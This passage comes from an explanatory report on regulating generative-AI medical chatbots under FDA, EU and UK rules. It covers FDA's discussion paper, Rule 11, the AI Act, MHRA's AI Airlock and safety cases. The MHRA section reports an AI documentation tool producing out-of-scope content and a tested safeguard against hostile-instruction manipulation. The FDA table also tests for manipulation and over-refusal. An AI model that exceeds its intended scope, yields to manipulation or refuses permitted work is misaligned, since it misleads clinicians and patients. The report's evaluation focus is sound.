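The tool that explains a high potassium result to the doctor who ordered it could well qualify for the exemption, because the doctor can compare the explanation with the chart. The chest-pain app can't qualify, because the exemption covers advice to health professionals, and the man with chest pain lacks the training to check the app's reasoning. FDA's page on the exemption, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to software for patients and caregivers.

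Even then, the FDA doesn't review every health app. For low-risk products that meet the definition, it often uses "enforcement discretion", which means it doesn't expect the maker to register the product or apply for review. It does this especially for software that supports general wellness.

The FDA revised its guidance on both subjects on January 6, 2026. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics of the previous decision support guidance, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that it added conditions with no basis in the law. The commissioner at the time said the new versions would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI. Gonzalez and Newberger point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither document specifically mentions AI, and that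 the FDA issued both without asking for public comment, which is unusual for changes of this size.

ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* (2026) reports that the wellness guidance keeps the policy of leaving low-risk products alone. A maker can still lose that protection through its own claims. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* says the things that can bring a wellness product under FDA oversight include references to disease, use in time-critical situations and hints of clinical decision-making. An app that promised to tell indigestion from a heart attack would have all three.

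The FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software a day after the revisions, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). This left the agency with less written advice on clinical evidence for software when it asked the public seven months later what evidence generative AI should need.

### Why general chatbots stay outside

The FDA doesn't regulate general-purpose chatbots as medical devices, mainly because their makers don't offer them for diagnosis or treatment. OpenAI, for example, presents ChatGPT's health features as support for professional care. Someone who types the same message into ChatGPT and a dedicated chest-pain app might get nearly identical answers, but only the app's maker would have to consider FDA review.

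There is a reasonable case for not requiring FDA review of general-purpose chatbots, since search engines and encyclopedias also answer questions about chest pain without it. But a product's design can be evidence of its intended use. OpenAI hires physicians to write health rubrics and trains its models to recognise when a user needs care. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI is therefore designing a product to give medical advice, even if the company describes it differently.

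In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that many health uses of generative AI may fall outside its oversight, but does not say which. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) calls this a critical question for many developers. Crowell & Moring advises companies that have classified their products as exempt to reassess that classification, particularly if patients use the products, and even if the companies describe the content as educational.

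For now, companies mostly decide for themselves whether their AI features need regulatory review. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors that analyses a user's data and makes personal wellness recommendations. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it didn't need to submit the feature for review.

### What the FDA cleared when it cleared UpDoc

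On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc (file number K253281), a product that uses a language model to hold a conversation. UpDoc took the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

Some press coverage seems to contradict this. MedTech Dive published a statement that no device on the market uses generative AI "in a regulated way". In another article, it reported more cautiously that most of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA has authorised don't use generative AI.

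The difference probably depends on what counts as using a language model. According to Innolitics, UpDoc works under a clinician's supervision and uses a language model to talk with patients, but the medical result comes from fixed rules that always give the same output for the same input. In a device built this way, the model might ask a patient in everyday words for that morning's blood sugar, and a table approved by the doctor would then supply the insulin dose.

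If any product that contains a language model counts as a generative AI device, then UpDoc is one that has been cleared, and it is wrong to say that none has. That claim can be true only of devices in which a model writes the medical advice.

UpDoc's clearance is therefore a poor precedent for a chatbot that answers any question. Testers can check a fixed protocol one input at a time, as with older decision-tree chatbots, and they don't need a rubric to see whether a dose is right. But the conversation can still cause harm if, for example, the model interprets "one eighty" as "one eighteen" and the protocol then applies its rules to the wrong number.

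### A discussion paper with 26 questions

The FDA published its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on August 18, 2026, and took comments until October 19. The paper is 30 pages long and contains 26 questions. The agency states on its web page for the paper that the document is neither draft nor final guidance, proposes no change of policy, and doesn't set out what evidence future applications should contain.

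Formal policy could be years away. Covington's lawyers point to the FDA's earlier work on AI devices, where a discussion paper came out in 2019, an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance only years later. But they note that the FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans (makers' advance descriptions of how they will alter a device after release) in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. Ideas in the new paper could likewise influence decisions about individual products long before they become rules.

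### Chest pain on the FDA's grid

The FDA first proposes judging a product's risk on a grid with two axes. One axis is how independently the software acts, and its four levels are giving information, directing someone towards an action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output.

Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low on the grid, while advice about whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain or about adjusting a dose of long-acting insulin ranks high, even though the software only produces words. Among programs that prescribe drugs, one that orders antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that orders clot-dissolving drugs for a stroke.

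In the paper, the FDA considers whether products for patients belong higher on the scale of consequences, because patients, like the man with chest pain, are less able to spot a wrong answer. The FDA would judge how directive an answer is by its substance, so an answer that tells the patient what to do would still count as an instruction if the chatbot added "talk to your doctor". It would also look at how whole conversations develop. As Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains, a chatbot might begin with general facts about chest tightness and gradually start telling the user what to do. The FDA treats both under-triage and over-triage as safety problems.

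Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, compares the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. The comparison is only partly accurate. When software acts alone, nobody can intercept its mistakes, so each one is more likely to hurt someone. But neither axis of the grid measures how often the software makes mistakes, so that rate would have to come from testing.

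The grid also sets no standard for how much testing is enough. Covington's lawyers point out that the FDA describes many kinds of evidence but doesn't match them to regions of the grid, or explain how the grid relates to the three existing device classes, which run from low to high risk. A developer could agree that its chest-pain app belongs near the top of the grid and still not know which studies to run.

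### Ten abilities to test

The FDA calls its approach "competency-based" and models it loosely on how medicine trains and assesses doctors. A maker would first run benchmark tests, then carry out clinical confirmation. The benchmarks cover ten elements, and each maker would use the ones relevant to its product:

| Element | What a tester would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | How quickly the device escalates as a case develops, and whether it reassures people wrongly |
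| Staying within its purpose | Whether users can manipulate it into other tasks, and whether it refuses too much |
| Knowing its limits | False confidence about disputed or outdated information |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, unsafe drug combinations, special groups of patients |
| Gathering information | Good follow-up questions, and no settling on a diagnosis too early |
| Working with numbers | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions, impossible values |
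| Communication | Wording people understand, empathy, no pressure, no encouragement to trust it blindly |
| Consistency | The same advice after repeats, rewording, reordering and long conversations |
| Performance across groups | Differences by demographic group, dialect, accent and reading ability |
| Acting safely (for devices that carry out tasks) | Noticing when a tool fails, and asking a human before irreversible steps |

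Rubric scores would be one way of marking the tests. According to Innolitics, the FDA's principles call for rubrics that experts have validated or that are based on clinical guidelines. HealthBench partly meets this standard because physicians wrote its criteria, and it could provide evidence on emergencies, clinical knowledge and communication.

HealthBench would provide much less evidence about whether a chatbot gets numbers right, because its rubrics miss most wrong doses and thresholds. A set of dosing problems with known answers would test this better, and a computer could mark it. HealthBench also provides limited evidence about how well a chatbot gathers information, because nobody answers the chatbot's questions. A single run can't show whether the chatbot is consistent.

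Assessing each element separately could also keep good points from hiding a dangerous failure, as they did in the thorough answer to the man with chest pain. If the FDA required a pass mark for each element, a good result for communication could not make up for a failure to recognise emergencies.

The FDA would want makers to fix their methods and acceptance criteria before testing, which at least stops a company from choosing a pass mark after seeing its score. Lenz objects that the paper doesn't discuss how to derive those criteria for software whose outputs vary and whose behaviour may keep changing, and thinks this question should have come first. The objection is especially strong for rubrics, because nothing about a score of 65% makes it a pass or a fail, and a company could set a low pass mark in advance and then meet it.

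### The finished product and its grader

The FDA would ask makers to test the finished device in the setup people will use. Testing only the underlying language model would not be enough, because instructions, medical sources, safety filters and the user interface also affect the answers.

GPT-5.4 scored about 11 points higher on HealthBench Professional inside ChatGPT for Clinicians than by itself. A startup that builds a chest-pain app on GPT-6 Astra can't rely on Astra's published scores, because the app may be better or worse than the model inside it.

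Device makers often know little about the model their device uses. The FDA suggests that companies such as OpenAI could file confidential information about a model's training data, known failures in healthcare and planned updates. With the model company's permission, a device maker could then refer to that file in its own application. Filing would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make it useful when model companies have little incentive to disclose anything.

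The FDA also lists three problems with public benchmarks: models may have been trained on the questions, scores may cluster near the top, and the cases may not represent real patients. HealthBench has at least the first two problems to some degree. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether qualified outside organisations could keep test cases secret and run parts of the assessment. Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores between products.

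Whoever marks the answers should be independent of both the device maker and the company that developed the underlying model. The FDA would apply the same rule to language-model graders. Most published HealthBench scores for OpenAI's models wouldn't meet this standard, because OpenAI wrote the test, built the model being tested and built the usual grader, though it didn't publish those scores as part of a device application. The startup wouldn't meet it either if it built its app on Astra and had GPT-4.1 grade the answers. It would need human experts or a grader from another company. Using another company's model would remove the most obvious source of favouritism, but not the errors that models from different companies share.

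Innolitics has lobbied for model graders since 2024, and builds them for a fee. It argues that a company could save money by paying experts to mark 1,000 reports instead of 10,000, then using those to prepare a model that marks the rest. This could work well if the company also checks a new sample by hand, especially the answers that the model passed. Otherwise, a grader that misses wrong doses will miss them throughout the other 9,000 reports.

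### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA accepts that benchmarks may not show how a device performs in real clinical use. It therefore proposes a second step, clinical confirmation, which could take five forms:

| Form | What happens | Does anyone act on the device's answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The device responds to information from past patients | No |
| Shadow deployment | The device runs during live care, but its answers stay hidden | No |
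| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the device | Only as part of a role |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge how the device handled real cases | Not necessarily |
| Prospective study | People use the device and researchers follow what happens, sometimes in a randomised trial | Yes |

Rubrics could help to mark the answers in any of these. They would still have the same weaknesses, but the inputs would be better. For example, retrospective evaluation would replace messages written by a language model with messages from real patients, like "chest tight after curry, what can i take". That would address part of the fourth premise, that test conversations resemble real ones.

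The fifth premise, that good answers lead to good decisions, is harder to test. In the first two forms, nobody sees the answer in time to act on it. Actors can show whether the device asks good questions, but an actor playing a heart attack patient won't forget to mention sweating unless the omission is scripted. Only a prospective study directly tests what patients do.

The FDA says not every device would need one. Skipping it seems reasonable for the lab tool, whose maker could learn a lot by running it silently in a hospital (shadow deployment) and asking doctors to check its explanations. Skipping it would be a mistake for a chest-pain app. In the Oxford experiment, shadow deployment would have recorded how well the models did alone but missed how much worse their users did.

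The FDA also asks what a device's performance should be compared with. One option is the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians, and another is "a median clinician in practice". Wilson Sonsini's lawyers add two less familiar options from the paper. The FDA might assess the clinician and the device as a team for some products, or it might compare the device with what would probably happen without it, such as a clinician's unaided judgement, a long wait for a specialist, or no care at all.

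The choice of comparison could decide whether a product passes. An app that catches 80% of heart attacks looks good compared with no care, but it misses four times as many as a doctor who catches 95% (both percentages are invented).

The FDA also asks how makers should choose sample sizes, acknowledging that some of these studies may have too few participants to measure effectiveness in the usual way. Lenz considers the five methods reasonable and says they have already been used for other kinds of device, but expects sample sizes and statistics to be the difficult part.

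### Less proof before release, more checking after

The most disputed idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if the maker monitors it closely afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests on a schedule and whenever the device changes, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and use statistical checks to detect drift, a gradual change in performance as users, data or the underlying model change.

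Innolitics strongly favours trading studies before release for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release tests one version of the model on one group of people, months before launch, and can bankrupt a small company before it has sold anything. Monitoring covers the product people use and can catch problems nobody predicted. The Kenyan trial that measured treatment failure gives this argument some support, because the model it tested was out of date by the time the results appeared.

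Patients would be exposed to any problem until monitoring found it. Suppose an app has 10,000 conversations a day and makes a severe error in one of every 10,000, or about 30 a month. Clinicians who reviewed 500 randomly chosen conversations a month would have only about a 5% chance of seeing even one of these errors. They would do better by concentrating on possible emergencies, but the conversations would not show what happened to users afterward. Someone would have to contact the users to find out.

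The FDA also asks whether other AI systems could do some of the monitoring, and how to test those systems. An automatic monitor could read every conversation, but it might raise too many false alarms, like the fact-checker that Farrow and colleagues tried.

Lenz doubts that the FDA will go through with the trade. A guidance document already allows data collected after release to fill some gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience the FDA has been reluctant to use that option.

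A current FDA pilot, TEMPO (Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes), goes further than the paper by letting companies release products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. According to MedTech Dive, one participant is Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone.

### Who answered, and who has the authority

More than 500 comments were submitted, and their advice differed widely, according to *Stakeholders offer competing views on FDA's regulatory approach*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The commenters included patients, healthcare providers and device companies (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

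Provider groups want the FDA to hold developers responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). Doctors have an obvious interest in developers being held responsible, but the evidence partly supports them. In the Kenyan trial, experts faulted most of the clinical officers' responses to the tool's red alerts.

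In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports judging devices by both independence and consequences, and calls the grid a real advance. But it warns that a poorly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools, discourage investment, or hand leadership in medical AI to foreign competitors. It also asks the FDA not to apply the grid to software that doesn't legally count as a device, which would leave the regulatory status of general chatbots unchanged.

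In an earlier consultation on AI devices, the trade group AdvaMed opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every product and argued that existing quality rules already provide strong ways to check devices after release, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed had also told the FDA that the agency's powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted new routes to approval, as Al-Faruque (2025) reports in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*.

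It is unclear whether the FDA's powers are sufficient, and the agency says its paper doesn't address the question. Lenz thinks that the proposals for testing before release fit within existing processes but that those for monitoring may require new authority. Current quality rules require makers to recheck a device when they change its design, but a chatbot can change without any decision by its maker, either through drift or because a supplier updates the underlying model.

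If Lenz is right, the FDA could already ask for less evidence before release, but might need Congress to act before it could require all of the monitoring meant to compensate. Patients would then face the extra risk before they got the protection, which might never come. The FDA could avoid this by relaxing its demands only for makers whose monitoring it can enforce.

### Prescriptions in Utah

States can act without waiting for the FDA, because they decide who may practise medicine and prescribe drugs. In January 2026 Utah began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose AI system renews some routine prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and the system would then renew prescriptions in that class without review.

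On the FDA's grid, this software acts alone, though the consequences vary with the drug. Utah can relax its own prescribing rules but can't change the federal definition of a device. The initial review is also small, since by the rule of three, 250 renewals without a severe error are compatible with a true severe-error rate of up to 1.2%, or about 1 in 83.

Renewing a prescription is a much narrower job than a consultation because a doctor has already made the diagnosis and chosen the drug. The system mainly has to detect when something has changed, such as a pregnancy, a new medicine or failing kidneys. Testers could write cases for each of those changes and check whether the system stops the renewal.

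## What European and British regulators ask for

In the European Union, the maker of the chest-pain app would need a certificate from an outside reviewer before selling the app. EU law also covers more health software than US law because it has no broad exemption for tools that support clinicians. The tool that explains a potassium result to a doctor could avoid FDA review, but it would probably count as a medical device in the EU.

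### Rule 11

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since 2021, defines a device by the medical purpose its manufacturer intends. *Chatbots in medicine* (Nehme, Schneider and colleagues) describes how a team at Geneva University Hospitals kept its chatbot, confIAnce, outside this definition. The chatbot gives the public general information about chronic diseases. It draws only on texts that the hospital's primary care doctors maintain, doesn't answer questions those texts don't cover, and doesn't interpret anyone's personal data. A chatbot that told the man with chest pain whether he needed an ambulance would be giving personal medical advice, so its maker would have to treat it as a device.

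General chatbots fall outside both the MDR and FDA review because their makers don't claim a medical purpose for them. OpenAI still excluded users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026.

Rule 11 of the MDR sets the risk class of software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment. The class depends on the worst harm that such a decision could cause:

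| Possible harm from the decision | Class |
|---|---|
| Death or irreversible deterioration of health | III |
| Serious deterioration of health, or surgery | IIb |
| Anything less | IIa |

Most other software is in Class I, and its makers can certify it themselves. For the higher classes, a notified body (a private organisation that an EU country has approved for this work) reviews the technical file and audits the company.

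Read literally, Rule 11 puts the chest-pain app in Class III, because a man who stays at home with a heart attack can die. The lab tool might also belong above Class IIa, since very high potassium can stop the heart. MDCG's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025), from a group of member states' representatives, is more lenient. For critical conditions, its table puts software that diagnoses or treats in Class III, but software that only guides the next step, such as triage software, in Class IIb. The guidance isn't legally binding.

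By default, the MDR requires Class III devices to undergo a clinical investigation, meaning a study of the device in human participants. The maker of a Class IIb app can more easily rely on other clinical data, so it might never have to observe anyone with chest pain using the app.

### What a rubric score could support

Whatever the class, the manufacturer has to carry out a clinical evaluation. European guidance from 2020 divides this into three parts for software.

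The manufacturer first shows a *valid clinical association*, meaning that the software's output is connected with the condition it concerns. For the app, this would be evidence that tightness, sweating and pain in the jaw predict a heart attack. Cardiologists have published plenty of this evidence, and a rubric score adds nothing to it. Showing the association is harder for a chatbot with a wide scope, because its maker would need such evidence for every condition it advises on.

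*Technical performance* is the software's ability to produce the intended output accurately and reliably from what the user enters. A rubric score is best suited to measuring this. If the intended output is advice to call an ambulance, a criterion that checks for this advice measures technical performance, provided the test includes enough emergencies and repeats each one. The maker would need to test doses separately, because rubrics miss most wrong doses.

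*Clinical performance* is the ability to produce clinically relevant output for the intended patients when the intended users operate the device in its intended setting. A score on conversations that a language model wrote is weak evidence of this. Having physicians apply the same rubric to messages from real patients with known diagnoses would be better. But the app is intended for someone who is frightened and alone, and the Oxford experiment found that people using a chatbot did far worse than the chatbot alone. A notified body that took "intended users" seriously would ask for a study with such people.

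A manufacturer can sometimes use clinical data from an equivalent device. Nehme and colleagues explain that the two devices must be similar in design, conditions of use, principles of operation and critical performance, and that the manufacturer needs sufficient access to the other device's data. A startup would struggle to meet these conditions for a chatbot, even if a certified rival chatbot used the same language model. The rival's instructions, medical sources and safety filters would differ, and its maker would have little reason to share its files.

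The MDR requires manufacturers to keep collecting data on safety and performance after certification, throughout the device's life. Manufacturers of devices in Class IIa or above must also write periodic safety reports, which notified bodies review every year for Classes IIb and III.

### Two certified products

The German company Validated Medical Information obtained a Class IIb certificate in 2025 for Prof. Valmed, an assistant that uses a language model to answer doctors' questions from a library of selected medical documents. The certificate shows that a product built on a language model can pass a European review. But the MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and Class III devices, so a doctor who wants to know how often Prof. Valmed gives a wrong dose has to ask the company.

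There is more public evidence for Limbic Access, a British chatbot that helps people refer themselves for talking therapy and gathers information for the therapist. The chatbot has Class IIa certification under the UK's own rules. In 2024, the company's researchers reported in *Nature Medicine* on 129,400 patients of National Health Service (NHS) services in England. Referrals rose by 15% at services that used the chatbot and by 6% at comparable services that didn't, with larger increases among ethnic minorities.

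No rubric can provide this kind of real-world evidence, but the study was observational and its authors had a stake in the product. It was published after certification, so the certification can't have been based on it. The study measured access to care, and a rise in referrals doesn't show whether the chatbot recognised every patient at immediate risk of suicide.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

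The EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second set of requirements for "high-risk" systems. Lawyers had disagreed about whether these would apply to medical devices that were already heavily regulated. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* says that a political agreement in May 2026 confirmed that they do. The requirements apply to devices that need an outside review, so an AI device in Class IIa or above is high-risk, while a self-certified one usually isn't.

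Much of the AI Act repeats what device makers already do, such as managing risks and keeping technical files, but some of it goes further. Test data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is for, which is directly relevant to the assumption that test conversations resemble real ones. People must be able to oversee the system and be aware of their own tendency to trust it too much. The maker must also state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how that accuracy was measured. A company could report a rubric score there, but the Act sets no minimum score.

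The Act also requires companies that develop general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, to document their models' abilities and limits for businesses that build on them. The law firm CMS notes that these rules have applied since August 2025. The FDA has only suggested that model companies might file such information voluntarily.

An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the high-risk requirements. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and education, must comply from December 2, 2027, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws must comply from August 2, 2028. The Luxembourg business federation FEDIL includes medical devices in the second group, whose original date was August 2, 2027.

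The date for most medical devices is therefore August 2, 2028. The chest-pain app could be an exception, because Annex III also lists systems for triaging emergency patients. IPN's *EU "Digital Omnibus on AI"* notes that some medical devices may also fall under that annex. A company whose chatbot decides who needs an ambulance would be wise to plan for December 2027.

MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, reports in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* that device makers remain subject to both the AI Act and medical device law. Lawmakers could still change this. In March 2026 the European Parliament voted to move products with their own safety laws, including medical devices, to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to them directly, but negotiators dropped the change for devices.

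But the European Commission had proposed the same move for devices in December 2025, in a separate revision of the MDR. If lawmakers adopt that proposal as written, AI requirements for devices would come through the device rules instead, and the 2028 date would matter much less. The proposal would also reword Rule 11, which could put some software in a lower class. A chatbot that dropped to Class I would not need a notified body and, in most cases, would not have to comply with the high-risk rules.

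### Britain's older rules

The United Kingdom left the EU before the MDR applied. Northern Ireland follows the EU regulations, but Great Britain still uses rules based on the directives that the MDR replaced, which have no equivalent of Rule 11. Much health software there therefore ends up in Class I. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports official concern that makers classify many AI products as Class I themselves, so nobody else knows much about the risks. A chest-pain app might need a notified body's certificate in Northern Ireland, but only registration in Great Britain if its maker could argue that it gives no direct diagnosis.

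The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, treats AI, including chatbots, as a device if it is intended for a medical purpose. Other AI is outside its remit. It recently applied this to ambient voice tools, which listen to a consultation and write it up. A tool that only transcribes, summarises, drafts letters or suggests codes for a clinician to check is not a device.

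This line is hard to hold with a language model, as the MHRA found when it tested some.

### Inside the AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA works with developers to see how well its rules work for real products. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) covers work from April 2025 to March 2026 on seven products chosen from 51 applications. The developers ran the tests themselves, and some products were included only in workshops.

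The most informative case is TORTUS, an ambient voice tool that nobody had programmed to do more than document the consultation. Its developer found content that went beyond the tool's intended purpose in about 39% of notes from real use without safeguards, and in 20% with them. The developer also found that disclaimers didn't prevent such content.

TORTUS's developer tested its two safeguards in a simulation and in real use. The first, which removes invented content, worked in both. The second was meant to block users who try to manipulate the tool with hostile instructions. It greatly reduced out-of-scope content in the simulation but made no significant difference in real use, because real users weren't trying to manipulate the tool. Experts advising the MHRA warned that developers may prepare for conditions that rarely occur and miss the variety found in real use. Test conversations have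 the same problem, which the developer could measure here because it had results from both settings.

A second case came from Numan, a company that offers weight-loss care. Workshop participants considered a chatbot that remembered earlier conversations, used biomarker results that a clinician had reviewed, and tailored its answers to the user's condition. Each feature seemed low-risk on its own, but together they made participants think of the product as a medical device. Participants gave weight to disclaimers when they discussed the question in the abstract, but once they saw concrete products, they judged them by what they did. OpenAI's description of its health features as support for professional care might not persuade such a panel.

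The MHRA also doubts that human review is a consistently reliable safeguard. TORTUS reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, or roughly one error in 90 by that measure, and workshop participants expected doctors to check its notes less carefully as they came to trust it. The MHRA suggests that developers could monitor this with measures such as how long clinicians spend on a review and how much they edit. The Kenyan trial gives reason for the same doubt, since clinical officers there often did not act on valid alerts.

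Some of the experts wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100. Clinicians replied that they couldn't promise 99% accuracy in their own notes, and that the seriousness of an error is often clear only afterwards. The participants preferred a measure that combines the frequency and severity of errors. The MHRA adds that a change can be statistically significant without mattering clinically. A developer who reports that a new model gained four points on HealthBench Professional has shown a statistically significant change, but would still have to show that the change makes patients safer.

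### Learner plates for AI

In September 2025 the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which gathered views from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations a year later. In an earlier consultation, 61% of respondents thought the current requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient, though people who answer consultations tend to have strong opinions.

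The best-known recommendation is staged authorisation, which MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares to a learner driver's L-plates. A new model would first work under close supervision and tight limits, then earn fuller authorisation by performing safely in practice. The Commission also wants continuous monitoring, fines for manufacturers that break the rules, and a public source for looking up a device's safety record. Another recommendation that matters for chatbots, listed in Robinson's *MHRA Sets Out 44 AI Recommendations for UK Healthcare* (2026), is that the MHRA should be able to tell which version of a device is in use. Without this, nobody could trace a bad answer to the model that gave it once the supplier had replaced that model.

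Staged authorisation resembles the FDA's idea of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring, but it adds a supervisor while the tool is in use. Supervision makes this approach safer but limits where it can work. The Commission suggests partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. A hospital could supervise the lab tool. The chest-pain app has no clinician beside the user, so its maker would first have to find a supervised setting, perhaps an emergency telephone line where a nurse hears the app's advice before the caller does.

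The government accepted all 44 recommendations on October 6, 2026, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) lists the first steps: draft guidance by December 2026 on how makers should manage changes to AI devices, a new phase of the Airlock on monitoring after release, and a consultation in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and in which class. Accepting the recommendations doesn't change the law, so makers can keep declaring their software Class I until that consultation leads to new rules.

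### Risk standards in the health service

A developer that wants to sell to the NHS in England must also meet requirements that apply to health software whether or not it is a medical device. The standard DCB0129 covers the manufacturer, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that deploys the software. Under both, a clinician trained in risk management, called the clinical safety officer, oversees a log of what could go wrong. For each hazard, the team rates how severe and how likely the harm is, decides what to do about it, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable.

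For the chest-pain app, one hazard would be telling a user with a heart attack to wait. The severity is obvious, but the manufacturer can't estimate the likelihood from a rubric average and would need to count under-triaged emergencies. The NHS organisation would need to consider its own patients, including those who write poor English or have no one to drive them to hospital.

Splitting the work between two parties is sensible, since a manufacturer can't know how a particular clinic will use its product. But the split requires an organisation that deploys the software. When the man opens ChatGPT at home, no such organisation is involved, and nobody has to keep a log. The MHRA's Airlock report recommends looking for ways to assign responsibility for products with few or no device requirements, but doesn't specify who should enforce them.

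### How the demands compare with those in the United States

Nehme and colleagues note that Europe and the United States both sort devices by risk, and that observers consider the MDR stricter about equivalence and about surveillance after release. The difference would be large for the chest-pain app:

| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews the app | The FDA | A notified body | An approved body, or nobody if it is in Class I |
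| Evidence before release | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, in many cases through similarity to an existing device | Clinical evaluation, with a clinical investigation by default in Class III | Clinical evaluation under the older rules |
| Rules written for AI | A discussion paper | The AI Act, for most devices from August 2028 | Guidance and consultations to come |

The European requirements are binding, but most of them date from before chatbots ran on large language models, and they don't say how to test a conversation. A developer could satisfy a notified body with a mediocre study, depending on how the reviewers interpret "clinical performance", and for a Class IIb product the public might never learn how good the study was. The FDA's non-binding paper is more useful to someone designing a test because it lists abilities to examine.

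A sensible company would use the American list to design its tests and the European categories to check what those tests leave out. It would still have to choose its own pass mark, because no regulator in the three jurisdictions has said what rubric score or rate of missed heart attacks is acceptable.

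## How to build a case for safety

A developer that chooses its own pass mark has to be able to defend it. In industries where a failure can kill people, companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the first formal safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, military aircraft and high-rise buildings.

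### Claim, argument and evidence

The claim in a safety case states what is safe, for whom and under which conditions. The evidence includes test results, studies with users and records of design decisions. The argument explains why that evidence is enough to support the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI systems for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument. A company makes the same mistake if it reports a score of 65 on HealthBench Professional and concludes that its chatbot is safe to consult. It leaves out the argument, which consists of the five premises.

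Feakins and colleagues also point out that nobody considers an aircraft safe just because it didn't crash during testing. Engineers make it safe through decisions at every stage of its design, and tests are only one check on those decisions. Work on a safety case therefore starts before there is a product to test and continues until the company withdraws it. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a safety case that a company writes to justify a decision it has already made.

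### The steps of ISO 14971

Much of the evidence comes from risk management. ISO 14971, the international standard for this in medical devices, also covers software. In it, ISO (2019) sets out a process that has four main steps before release:

1. List the hazards, meaning the potential sources of harm. The manufacturer starts from the intended use and adds any misuse it could reasonably foresee.
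2. Estimate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Risk is the combination of the two.
3. Reduce the risk. Engineers first try to remove the hazard altogether. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe.
4. Judge the remaining risk against limits set in advance.

The manufacturer then monitors whether its precautions work.

A rubric helps with only part of the second step. A physician who assigns −10 points to a mistake is rating its severity, but the points don't show how often the mistake happens in use. *A Multiassessment and Multiprofessional Agents Approach for Medical Chatbot Risk Estimation*, a study of automatic methods for detecting unsafe replies, also rates severity, on a five-point scale, but doesn't estimate likelihood.

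The first step is also harder for a chatbot than for most devices. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the example of software for detecting lung cancer on X-rays. A doctor can give it a new use just by asking it to rule out a lung abscess instead. The paper recommends that manufacturers work backwards from what users might do with the model, rather than treat the intended use as a fixed starting point.

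### An invented triage chatbot

Suppose a company builds a chatbot that tells adults whether to seek emergency care, see a doctor or stay at home. It runs on another company's language model, and no clinician reads the conversations. The safety case could claim that version 1.0 misses fewer than 5% of emergencies and sends no more than 10% of other users to an emergency department. All thresholds in this example are invented, and a real company would have to justify its own to clinicians and patients.

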